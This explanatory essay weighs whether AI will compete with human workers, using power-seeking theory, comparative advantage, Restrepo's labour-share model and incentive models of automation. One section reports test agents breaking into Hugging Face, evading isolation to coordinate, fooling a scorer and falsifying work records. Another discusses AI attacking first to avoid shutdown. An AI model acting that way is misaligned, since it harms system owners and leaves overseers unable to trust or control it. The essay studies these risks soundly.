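Another problem is that developers do not pick reward functions at random, so what holds for most reward functions may not hold for most of the ones developers would choose. If they want the robot to switch itself off, they can give that state the highest reward, and the optimal policy will do it. The proportion also depends on how the modeler describes the world. If the robot could switch itself off in any of five places, and the modeler listed these as separate final states, switching off would be best for five-eighths of the reward functions, although nothing important about the robot had changed.

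The theorem shows that a machine can have reason to seek power without any human motive, but not how likely a real machine is to do so. That likelihood depends on how training shapes the machine's goals and on how well its developers can tell what those goals are.

### Competing for electricity and land

Machines could also become rivals through the market, even if none of them resisted being switched off. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, the economist Anton Korinek (2018) imagines how the economy would look to a visitor from another galaxy, who would see two kinds of entity, people and machines, that both consume some of what the economy produces and help to produce more. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a two-part article on his work from the Darden School of Business, quotes him as saying that "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but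 that the economic function is the same.

In Korinek's model, output depends on human labour, machine labour and a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. People consume part of the output, and running and replacing machines uses the rest. Machines therefore help people if they add more to output than they use, and hurt them if they add less. If a machine uses 2 units of output a year, for example, adding only 1 unit leaves 1 less for people, while adding 5 leaves 3 more. Korinek calls the second case symbiosis. More productive machines can therefore be better for people.

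The danger comes from competition for resources that nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose a household can pay 10 a year to rent a hectare of farmland for growing food, and a data centre operator can pay 30 to rent it for solar panels. The owner rents it to the operator, and the household has to look elsewhere. If this happens often enough, land and food become more expensive, and people whose wages have not kept up can no longer afford what they need to live. Korinek compares this to a Malthusian race, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who thought population growth would keep outrunning the food supply.

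None of this requires the data centre to want anything. Korinek notes that absorbing resources takes no consciousness, and he thinks an economy run by machines for machines is possible. His later slides, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019), mention horses, which worked alongside people for centuries. Tractors then replaced them on farms without any hostility towards them. The slides also try to measure how much people and machines already use, assigning the $13.9 trillion of American consumption in 2018 to people and the $3.6 trillion of investment to machines. But the second figure covers investment of every kind, so we can learn little about AI from it.

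Treating machines as separate claimants also hides who is paying. A data centre's owner buys its electricity and expects to earn money from running it. For now, the household is competing with the owner and the owner's customers, who use the machine to outbid it. This distinction doesn't change the household's rent, but it affects what a government can do, because a government can tax an owner. Korinek's proposals include paying everyone a subsistence income, reserving some property rights for people and steering technological progress.

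The distinction may become less clear as machines do more of the buying and selling. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents able to carry out long, complex tasks with little human oversight may be at work across the economy within a decade. An agent that managed a company's money for years could accumulate a great deal of property, even though its owner held the legal title. People could still gain by trading with far more productive machines, but only if they earned enough to cover the rising cost of what they needed.

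### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack.

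METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A flaw in the test gave many of them impossible tasks, which they could pass only by fooling the scorer. Their written reasoning identified the attack as outside the assigned task. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their work.

Pinker had asked why an intelligent machine would want to disable its safeguards. These agents had a mundane reason, because the safeguards kept them from getting a passing score. No one had to give them ambition or resentment. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, but here people intended the agents to solve the security tasks honestly, while the agents' behaviour aimed at getting a good score. The two goals usually lead to the same behaviour, but they led to different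 behaviour when there was no honest way to pass.

One of the agents also took on the job of coordinating hundreds of others, and METR estimates that it gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agent wrote in its reasoning that too many agents were duplicating each other's work, which is a more practical reason than the bid for dominance that similar behaviour might suggest in a group of primates.

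Some agents even took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. This fits an argument in Bostrom's paper that software which can easily copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the goal. The agents had similar tasks and needed the same information, so one agent's failure could help many others pass.

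The break-in is therefore good evidence that agents can cooperate, deceive and cross boundaries in pursuit of a goal without any human motive, but poor evidence that they have a drive to dominate. If the agents had wanted power for its own sake, they should have sought control that did nothing for their scores, and METR's account suggests that their aims were much narrower. The incident also does not rule out that similar agents would seek lasting power in other conditions. These agents' goal ended with the test, and Turner and colleagues' theorem suggests that the incentive to keep options open is stronger when an agent cares about the distant future.

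There are also reasons for caution about METR's reading of the agents' aims, which rests largely on what the agents wrote as they worked. A model trained on human writing can produce human-sounding reasons whether or not they explain its behaviour. For example, some agents wrote with great excitement about finding one another, but this does not show that they felt any. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to review more than a thousand very long records.

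That last detail is awkward for Pinker, who expected "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". The incident partly matched his expectations, since the failure came to light before anything worse happened and outsiders helped to study it. But the safeguard had already failed by then, and people needed AI to help them understand what had happened.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of behaviour. Developers reward behaviour that scores well in training, so if cheating scores well, they can reinforce it without meaning to. LeCun and Zador are right that AI systems did not have to compete to survive and reproduce, but training is also a form of selection and can favour an agent that will do almost anything to pass a test.

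## The case from comparative advantage

Economists argue that there would still be reason to hire people even if machines obeyed their owners perfectly and did every kind of work better. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle behind Simon's forecast about bookkeepers and stenographers. Even someone who is worse at everything is usually less bad at some things than at others, and it makes sense to leave those things to them. Unlike Thiel's argument, this one does not require people to be better than machines at something, such as making decisions, and it does not depend on whether machines want anything.

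### Reports and care visits

A hypothetical economy produces only written reports and visits to look after elderly people at home. In one hour, a machine can write 100 reports or make 20 visits, while a person can write one report or make one visit. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up 5 reports for each visit it makes, while a person gives up only one. People therefore have the comparative advantage in visits.

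Suppose ten people and one machine each work for an hour, and customers want one visit for every five reports. The people make 10 visits. The machine makes another 5 in a quarter of an hour and writes 75 reports in the remaining time. As long as the machine does both jobs, a visit must sell for the price of 5 reports. If the price were higher, the machine's owner would earn more by moving it from reports to visits, which would bring the price back down. If it were lower, the owner would do the opposite. Each person makes one visit an hour and therefore earns the price of 5 reports. Total output is worth 150 reports, and the ten people earn 50 of them, or 33%.

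If the same ten people work beside 1,000 machine-hours, a visit still sells for 5 reports and each person still earns 5 reports an hour. But total output is now worth 100,050 reports, and the people's share is about 0.05%. Machines also make 9,995 of the 10,005 visits.

More machines leave the wage unchanged here, but better machines lower it if they improve at the workers' own job and raise it if they improve at other jobs. If machines become able to make 40 visits an hour, they give up only 2.5 reports for each visit, so the price of a visit and the wage both halve. If they become able to write 200 reports an hour instead, the wage doubles.

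A wage measured in reports is a poor guide to living standards, because people buy visits too. The table therefore also gives the hours a person must work to buy one visit and five reports.

| What a machine can do in an hour | Price of a visit, in reports | Hourly wage, in reports | Hours of work to buy one visit and five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 100 reports or 20 visits | 5 | 5 | 2 |
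| 200 reports or 20 visits | 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 reports or 40 visits | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 100 reports or 1,000 visits | 0.1 | 1 | 5.1 |

In the last row, machines have become so good at visits that people do better by writing reports. People's comparative advantage has switched, so someone who trained for years as a carer would have to find a different job.

### Why compute might stay scarce

The economics writer Noah Smith has made the best-known popular case that this principle will protect workers from AI. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people will have well-paid work. His reason is that AI needs computing capacity, or compute, to do work and people do not. However fast companies build data centres, compute is finite at any moment,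 so somebody has to decide what to use it for.

Smith imagines a unit of compute that could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI is five times better as a doctor, but using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so it makes more sense for the human doctor to see the patient. Smith adds that people in a society that AI has made very rich might happily pay $2,000 for that doctor's time or $300 for a haircut.

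Technologists often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap compute will become. He answers that no amount of compute can make comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the value of AI's best uses therefore keeps rising.

Smith is right that abundance does not abolish comparative advantage, but that does not mean wages will keep rising. In the example with reports and visits, a thousandfold increase in machine time did not raise the wage. Owners will also put compute to its most valuable uses first. Once they have done all the engineering worth more than $1,000, the next unit of compute goes into medicine and competes with the doctor. The value of compute would keep growing only if people kept finding better uses for it faster than its owners added more.

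*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* accepts that comparative advantage means some human labour will stay valuable, but points out that this does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Economists need a model of the whole economy to draw conclusions about those.

### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, begins *We Won't be Missed* (2025) with two premises. The first is that AGI arrives, which he takes to mean that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work that people do. This includes physical work, since computers can control machinery, and work that seems to need a human touch, though he allows that replacing a therapist might take a great deal of compute. The second is that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He also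 assumes competitive markets, in which workers and owners of compute each earn what they add to output.

Let c stand for the amount of compute that replaces one hour of a person's time in a particular kind of work. The amount of that work the economy gets done is then

work done = hours of human labour + (compute used ÷ c)

Total output depends on how much of each kind of work is done. It has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

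Restrepo divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. For output to grow forever, either the amount of this work must also grow forever or its value must rise without limit. His examples include food and energy production, science, logistics and national security. Output can keep growing without any increase in the amount of supplementary work or much increase in its value. His examples of this type include arts and crafts, hospitality, design and possibly the work of academic economists.

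He concludes that machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

In the example, people specialise completely but machines do both jobs, even though comparative advantage seems to call for machines to do one set of jobs and people to do the rest. Suppose instead that all 1,000 machine-hours went into reports while ten people made all the visits. There would be 100,000 reports and only 10 visits, and customers who wanted a visit for every five reports would bid the price of a visit far above 5. Owners would then move machines into visits until the price fell back to 5, by which point about half of all machine time would be going into visits. Restrepo notes that the economist David Ricardo's original example of two countries trading two goods implies only that at least one of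 them specialises. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and its own costs determine the price.

The same reasoning implies a limit on wages. In Restrepo's model, wages stop rising once a person costs as much as the compute that could do the same work. In Yango's formula with an elasticity of 2, however, wages keep rising as long as machine work grows, because human labour becomes relatively scarcer.

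If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run comes to

Y = A × (Q + S)

Here Q is the total supply of compute, and S is the amount of compute it would take to replace every worker. A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Labour and compute therefore add together, with each worker counting as a certain quantity of compute. That quantity is the largest c among the tasks the worker can do, because a worker contributes most by doing whatever saves the most compute. The wage is

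wage = A × c

In the example, one machine-hour adds 100 reports, so A is 100. Replacing a carer's hour takes one twentieth of a machine-hour, so c is 1/20, and the wage is 100 × 1/20 = 5.

People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than this formula gives. Suppose it took a tenth of a machine-hour to replace an hour of a potter's work. That much machine time is worth 10 reports, so owners would automate pottery if potters earned more than 10 reports an hour, and potters keep the work only because they earn less.

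### How quickly the labour share would fall

In the all-bottleneck case, workers' share of income is S/(Q + S). Since Q grows without limit and S does not, the share tends towards zero. Restrepo's paper takes its title from this result. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

By his own figures, this could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second at their peak, and he takes one person's work to be worth 10^15 to 10^18. For 8 billion people, that makes S between 8,000 and 8 million times the present supply of compute. World computing capacity grew a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007, and at that pace compute would take another 35 to 62 years to match human work and bring the labour share down to half. Faster growth would shorten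 this, and nobody knows how much compute a real job would need. But Restrepo also cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, and the labour share would then be far too small to measure.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Fradkin discuss the paper on their podcast and doubt that the labour share will fall to zero. Benzell gives more than a 90% chance that it falls from about 60% to between 5% and 20% within a century of AGI. He gives less than a 10% chance that it falls below 1% in that time, partly because some services may require a human by definition.

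Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. In the main version of Restrepo's model, A falls as compute grows and then settles above zero, so wages level off. In a second version, machines also do science, and better technology raises the output from any given amount of work, so output grows faster than compute. Restrepo draws no conclusion about pay from this, but his formula implies that production workers' wages would rise in step with technology, because each unit of compute they save would produce more and more, even though the labour share would still tend to zero. This partly supports Smith's belief that the value of compute will keep rising, as long as the reason is scientific progress and not the growing amount of compute.

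### Whether workers end up better off

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group will earn more than they did before AGI. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced everything in the old way, then with constant returns to scale they would make as much per head as people did before AGI. A competitive economy already uses everyone where they add most, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore have been adding at least as much outside the zone as they make inside it, and in competitive markets their wages equal what they add. In the example, people without machines need six hours of work to buy a visit and five reports. With machines they never need more than that, even in the last row of the table.

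This ingenious argument proves less than it seems to. It concerns total wages, so some workers can lose a great deal while others gain more. It also starts from an economy with no compute. People today already work with a great deal of automation, and their pay may be well above that starting point.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this second criticism in *Discussion*, their formal reply to Restrepo. They accept that going from no automation to complete automation could help workers, but think it unclear whether going from today's partial automation to complete automation would. In the table, for example, if machines go from 20 visits an hour to 40, a person has to work three hours to buy what two hours of work used to buy. That person has lost a third of their purchasing power, though they are still far better off than they would be without machines.

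Thompson and colleagues also question constant returns to scale. The model counts only labour and compute, but production also needs materials such as rare earth minerals, which more computing may not be able to supply. People may also reach a point where they want no more of something, or may want goods that are valuable mainly because others lack them. These objections matter for wages because A settles above zero only if extra compute always adds something useful. If minerals ran short, each new unit of compute would add less than the last. A and wages would both keep falling, since a worker is worth only the compute they save.

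The route to full automation may matter more to people alive today than where it ends. Restrepo compares two extreme cases. In the first, machines can already do a task, but compute is too scarce to use on it. Firms then automate gradually, workers have time to move, and total wages rise smoothly, though pay for a particular skill can fall for a while. In the second, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Wages for a skill can then jump up or down, and they drop suddenly once machines can do the last task that only people with that skill could do, because those people lose the extra pay they earned for being the only ones able to do it.

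Smith describes a similar result from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In Smith's summary, people with scarce skills do well while machines take over everything else, then lose much of their pay when machines take over the last task. Their wages do not fall to zero, but they go from being essential complements to machines to being poor substitutes for them. If so, a long period of rising wages would be weak evidence that automation was safe for workers.

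The economy may take a long time to get that far. Thompson and colleagues point out that microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have made up for a lot of this, improving language models from 2014 to 2023 by as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. But algorithms have limits too. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs fell by half every year. At that rate costs would fall about a thousandfold in ten years, so some of those tasks must be extremely expensive to automate.

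Their last objection is that the owners of AI companies may gain overwhelming power if most income goes to them, and workers might then be paid less than they add to output. In Restrepo's model, a carer earns 5 because rival employers would outbid anyone who offered 3. But the carer would get only 3 if the owners could agree among themselves to offer no more, or have the law changed in their favour. Thompson and colleagues therefore think governments may need to redistribute income. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, whose returns everyone shares.

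### When a wage does not buy a living

Even a wage above zero can be too small to live on. Smith, like Korinek, uses the example of horses. Their comparative advantage in pulling things did not save them when cars arrived, because the city land used for stables and the time people spent looking after horses had more profitable uses.

People likewise compete with machines for land and energy, as in Korinek's model. In the earlier example, an hour of the carer's work saves three minutes of machine time. Suppose the energy that supports the carer for each hour of work could run a machine for six minutes. If energy is the only thing limiting the number of machines, their owners will pay up to 10 reports for that energy, but the carer earns only 5. The carer's comparative advantage has not changed, but they can no longer afford to live. If the same energy could run a machine for only one minute,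 it would cost less than 2 reports, and the carer could easily pay. When energy limits the number of machines, workers can support themselves only if their work saves more machine time than the energy used to support them could power.

One commenter on the forum post *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that people would have a comparative advantage "only in theory" if AI could replace them perfectly and needed fewer physical resources than a person needs to live and work. In that case, the commenter says, it would make more economic sense to use those resources for machines. Another participant agrees, but calls perfect replacement a very big "if".

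Restrepo's zone without AGI is vulnerable to the same problem. Benzell gives the example of a worker who could leave for the forest and live by making things there, but not if a far more productive machine had already used up the trees. Benzell nevertheless put the chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today at 70% before discussing the paper and 71% afterwards. Restrepo concedes that his argument about wages fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other finite resources. He expects the harm to be limited, since AGI should also help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it did not, he adds, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise.

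That reply is correct within his model, but people who own nothing but their labour get no share of the rise. The claim that people as a group can't lose therefore depends on who owns the resources, or on whether a government taxes the owners and shares out the money.

Smith answers that energy may not be what limits machines. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have not changed much over time, so something else must be making compute expensive, and chip factories, unlike energy, cannot be used to produce food. If chips are the scarce input, machine owners have less reason to bid energy away from households. This reduces the danger but does not remove it, because owners would compete harder for energy as soon as they had more chips than they could power.

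Smith also gives examples of markets taking necessities away from people. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short. Growing crops for distant buyers may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He thinks most governments would step in if human lives were at stake. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he made this condition much more prominent. He wrote that the real economic danger is AI using up too much land and energy, and called for some kind of legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap Senator Bernie Sanders proposes.

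In the example, the ten people earn the same wage whether there is one machine-hour or 1,000, so such a limit on the number of machines would not lower their pay. It would reduce the owners' income, though, and could slow the scientific progress that might raise everyone's income.

### Taking instead of trading

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, an essay in reply to Smith, objects that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the conditions it was meant for. One is that both sides keep what they have and can only trade, but a stronger party can also take. A settler who wants grain can buy it from the farmer who grows it, or drive the farmer away and plough the field. The principle implies that buying grain is better than refusing to trade, but it does not compare buying with seizing the land.

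Smith assumes that people will go on owning AI, though he worries that AI might successfully demand ownership of itself. Powerful AI systems with goals of their own might have as little reason to respect human property as the settler did. Trade would protect people only if an AI gained more from it than from taking their land and energy.

In the example, the machine working alone produces output worth 100 reports. With ten people beside it, it still produces 100, and the extra 50 goes to the people as wages. The machine gives up 5 reports for each visit it makes, so its owner gains nothing by buying visits from people at 5 reports each. Restrepo's formula implies the same for the long run, since the owners of compute earn A × Q whether or not anyone else works. If the people's land could power one more machine-hour, whoever controlled the machines would gain 100 reports by taking the land.

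In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a legal remedy for conflict between people and AI. They expect AI companies to build systems that act independently and have goals that differ at least partly from their owners'. Because the law treats AI as property, an owner may switch off or reprogram such a system at any time, and governments would help the owner if the AI resisted. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first, people have a reason to fear that it will, and each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

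Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although both could have had 3. These numbers are illustrative, but the structure is the one Salib and Goldstein describe.

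They argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already do. People and AI systems could then trade with confidence. For example, a person might provide computing power for an AI to use as it pleased in exchange for a cancer treatment. If trade added 2 to each side's payoff from peace, peace would be worth 5 and a surprise attack only 4. A lasting peace would then be possible, but each side would need some confidence in the other, because attacking would still be the best response to an attack.

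Salib and Goldstein explain why simpler legal changes would not work. A contract between people and AI not to destroy each other is useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Threatening to punish a misbehaving AI adds little deterrence when the AI already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off would help the AI only by making people worse off, and people couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI became more capable. Trade is different because it benefits both sides with each exchange and takes place in many small steps that courts can enforce.

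Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends heavily on the AI gaining from trade. In their illustration, trade must add more than 1 to the AI's payoff, or a surprise attack remains the better choice. Early on, trade could add far more than that, because machines would still need people for work they could not do. But as machines learned to do all the bottleneck work, the AI's gain would shrink towards zero. Salib and Goldstein suggest that comparative advantage could keep people valuable to AI long after it surpasses them. In Restrepo's model, people's work would also keep its value, but the AI would gain almost nothing from buying it.

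In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. A coauthor replied that this depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods, and mentioned cost disease, people's tendency to spend a growing share of their income on services that machines have not made cheaper. Cost disease could keep people paying human workers for a long time, but only in services that remain expensive to automate.

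Salib and Goldstein limit their claims to AI of what they call moderate power, strong enough to resist people but not to be sure of winning. Within that range, the risk of losing a war gives an AI a reason to keep the peace, even if it gains little from trade. They accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from people and face no danger in attacking them. Contract and property rights would then be of little use to people, because no court could enforce them against such a system.

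## The case that lacking motives makes a machine easier to substitute

Comparative advantage is about what people and machines can produce. It leaves out that people have wants of their own, so an employer has to persuade them to take a job and stay in it, and they may still shirk, quit or strike. An employer doesn't have these problems with a machine that wants nothing. Thiel offers machines' lack of wants as a reason they won't compete with workers, but it also gives employers a reason to prefer machines.

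### The price of effort

Suppose a company hires someone for a project that succeeds 60% of the time if they coast and 90% of the time if they work hard. They would want at least 10 in return for working hard. The company can't see how hard they work, so it can pay only for success.

With a bonus of b, working hard gives the worker 0.9b − 10 on average, and coasting gives them 0.6b. They will work hard only if

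0.9b − 10 ≥ 0.6b

The bonus must therefore be at least 33.3. Someone who works hard gets it 90% of the time, so expected pay is 30, although 10 would be enough to compensate for the effort. Economists call the other 20 a rent, which here means pay beyond what would make the job worth taking. The company has to pay it because a worker who coasts might also get the bonus by luck.

Now suppose a machine can do the job equally well for 25. The company saves 5 by replacing the worker, but the worker loses 20, so together they are 15 worse off. That 15 is the difference between the 25 worth of electricity, chips and other resources the machine uses and the 10 worth of effort the job would have taken a person. The company would make a similarly wasteful choice at any machine cost between 10 and 30.

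This assumes the worker has nothing else to do. If their time were worth more than 15 in another job, replacing them would be efficient. The waste also depends on the worker being unable to put their own money at risk. If the company paid 13.3 for success and charged 20 for failure, the worker would have the same reason to work hard, and their average pay would be only 10. Few employees could afford that contract. Closer supervision would also reduce the rent, since a company that could see effort could pay 10 for it.

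*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) estimates this kind of waste in the American economy. In the paper's model, a firm compares the cost of a machine with the wage it pays, not with what the worker could produce elsewhere. The firm therefore automates too many of the jobs that pay rents, or wages above the value of the worker's time elsewhere. The paper estimates that from 1980 to 2016 automation moved workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their time was worth elsewhere. The cost savings would have raised productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of these jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain.

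Those figures support the argument only in part. The rents in the study can come from union bargaining or licensing rules as well as from the need to motivate people, and the model doesn't separate these sources. The study also covers a period before modern AI.

### When a tool makes coasting easier

Human motives can also make AI harmful to workers who keep their jobs. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only slightly easier. Workers are then more tempted to settle for acceptable work, and employers have to pay more to prevent it.

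Suppose careful work costs a worker 12, coasting costs 2, and success is worth 100 to the company. The difference is still 10, so expected pay for careful work is 30 and the company's expected profit is 60. Paying 2 for coasting would give it a profit of 58. An AI assistant then cuts the cost of coasting to 1 and leaves careful work at 12. Careful work now needs expected pay of 33, which reduces profit to 57, so the company accepts coasting and makes 59. The assistant made the work easier, but it left the company 1 worse off and eliminated the worker's rent of 18.

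Fahn and colleagues show that workers may adopt such a tool on their own even when it leaves both them and their employers worse off. This conclusion depends on which kind of work the tool makes easier. A tool that made careful checking easier would have the opposite effect, and good work would cost employers less.

### Whom an employer replaces in a team

Machines that never shirk also affect the incentives of the people around them. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work one after another. Each member sees whether the previous one did their part, but not whether that member was a person or a machine. The employer sees only whether the project succeeds, and has one AI agent that always works and costs the same as a person's effort.

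Suppose a project has three people, and effort costs each of them 10. If all three work, the project is certain to succeed, and each person who shirks halves its chance. In an all-human team, anyone who sees the previous person shirk will shirk too. If the first person shirks, the other two follow and the chance of success falls to one in eight, so a bonus of 11.4 is enough to keep the first person working. If the last person shirks, nobody follows and the chance falls only to one in two, so the last person needs a bonus of 20.

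An AI agent stops the shirking from spreading because it works regardless of what the person before it did. The table applies Cheng and colleagues' formulas to this team. When the employer uses the AI agent, the total includes 10 for it.

| Whom the employer replaces | First person's bonus | Middle person's bonus | Last person's bonus | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.4 | 13.3 | 20 | 44.8 |
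| Middle person | 20 | – | 20 | 50.0 |
| First person | – | 13.3 | 20 | 43.3 |
| Last person | 13.3 | 20 | – | 43.3 |
| First (45% of the time) or last (55%) | 13.3 | 16.3 | 20 | 42.7 |

Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a team of three, the best plan never replaces the middle person with AI. Doing so costs more than using no AI at all, because the first person could then shirk without anyone following suit, and would need a much bigger bonus to keep working.

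They also find that the employer should choose at random whom to replace, for example by using AI on some shifts and not on others. If the middle person knew each time whether the first or the last person was the machine, they would need a bonus of 13.3 or 20, which averages 17.0 over time. The whole advantage of randomizing in this example is that a bonus of 16.3 is enough when they don't know, because the bonus needed rises faster and faster as shirking becomes safer.

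The first and middle people get bigger bonuses, while the last person's bonus stays the same. But the last person now works less than half the time, so what they earn beyond the cost of their effort falls from 10 to 4.5. The middle person's net earnings rise from 3.3 to 6.3. In some teams, the employer will leave the AI idle part of the time, because an AI that is certain to work makes shirking too safe for everyone else.

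In this example, AI's lack of motives therefore protects some people. Cheng and colleagues find that the employer would prefer an AI agent that shirked whenever the previous person did. Such an agent would permanently replace the last person, and the total cost would fall to 34.8. The protection also depends on AI being scarce. Three AI agents would cost 30, so an employer who had them would replace the whole team.

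The assumption that AI never shirks is also doubtful. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to fool a scorer, and an employer who had paid them for honest work would have suffered much the same loss as from shirking. In the first example, if checking the machine costs more than 5, the worker is again cheaper.

### Who gets the decision

People may also put less effort into a decision when they expect a machine to make it for them. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans have modelled how an employer should choose whether to give a decision to a person or to AI. AI may follow the employer's aims more closely, but the employer needs to preserve the person's initiative. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), relying on AI risks letting people "fall asleep at the wheel".

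A hypothetical buyer for a chain of shops picks the right supplier 90% of the time after investigating and 50% of the time by guessing. The buyer dislikes investigating and does it only if it raises the chance of being right by at least 20 percentage points. Without AI, investigating adds 40 points, so the buyer does it. The company then introduces an AI system that is right 80% of the time, and the buyer can either accept its suggestion or investigate. Investigating now adds only 10 points, so the buyer accepts the AI's suggestion instead, and the company makes the right choice 80% of the time rather than 90%.

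The company might have done better with a less accurate AI. If the AI were right only 65% of the time, investigating would raise accuracy by 25 points, to 90%, and the buyer would keep investigating. The company could also let the buyer make the whole decision without AI. Even if the buyer then wrongly chose a friend's firm in 5% of cases, the company would be right 85% of the time. Once the AI is right more than 90% of the time, the company has little reason to involve the buyer.

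Athey concludes that organisations "need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs. A larger reward for good decisions might keep the buyer investigating, but it would make a person cost more to employ.

### What motives are worth

Motives can also save an employer money. In the first example, suppose the worker would feel ashamed of coasting, and the shame would be as bad as losing 6. The bonus then has to cover only the remaining 4 of the cost of effort, so it falls to 13.3 and expected pay falls to 12, which is less than the machine's price of 25. Even shame worth 2 would bring expected pay down to 24, still below that price. But with shame worth 6, the worker keeps the job by giving up most of the rent, gaining 2 from the job instead of 20.

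Care matters most where nobody can measure the result. An employer can't easily pay a bonus for what a caring nurse notices beyond the care plan. Ambition can be useful too, since someone who wants a promotion may fix a problem nobody assigned to them. People may also refuse harmful orders, which limits what those in charge can do. AI agents can now take unassigned steps, but the July break-in showed that they may take steps their owner would have forbidden.

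People also learn on the job. A junior accountant who checks routine entries today may be able to spot fraud in ten years, and Fahn and colleagues cite research on how automating junior work can remove this chance to learn. A firm that compares a junior employee with a machine on this year's output leaves out that later benefit. The firm may have little reason to count it, because employees can take their training to a competitor, as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) points out in *The Turing Trap*. A machine can't quit, and developers can copy an improvement in one AI system to many others. Learning is therefore a good reason for society to keep training people, but a weaker one for any single firm.

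### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's main argument is about machines' abilities. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its answers could pass for a person's, and many researchers have since treated human-like intelligence as their goal. Brynjolfsson argues that machines that imitate people tend to replace them, while machines that do what people cannot tend to make them more productive. If people stop being necessary for production, they lose bargaining power at work and then in politics. They then fall into what Brynjolfsson calls the Turing Trap, in which they depend on whoever controls the machines and cannot demand a better deal.

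He thinks imitation also creates less value. If the inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Most of the economic value created since then has come from new goods and services, which also brought new kinds of work. About 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

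Brynjolfsson blames three groups for too much automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people prove that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing job than to redesign the business. Governments tax labour more heavily than machinery. In the first example, a 20% payroll tax would raise the worker's cost from 30 to 36, so the company would buy even a machine that cost 35.

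Brynjolfsson's distinction between machines that imitate people and machines that extend them is not always clear, and he notes that complements and substitutes can be hard to tell apart in practice. An automatic telephone switch worked nothing like an operator but still replaced one. To replace a worker, a machine needs only to produce the same result, and a method very unlike a person's may do that more cheaply.

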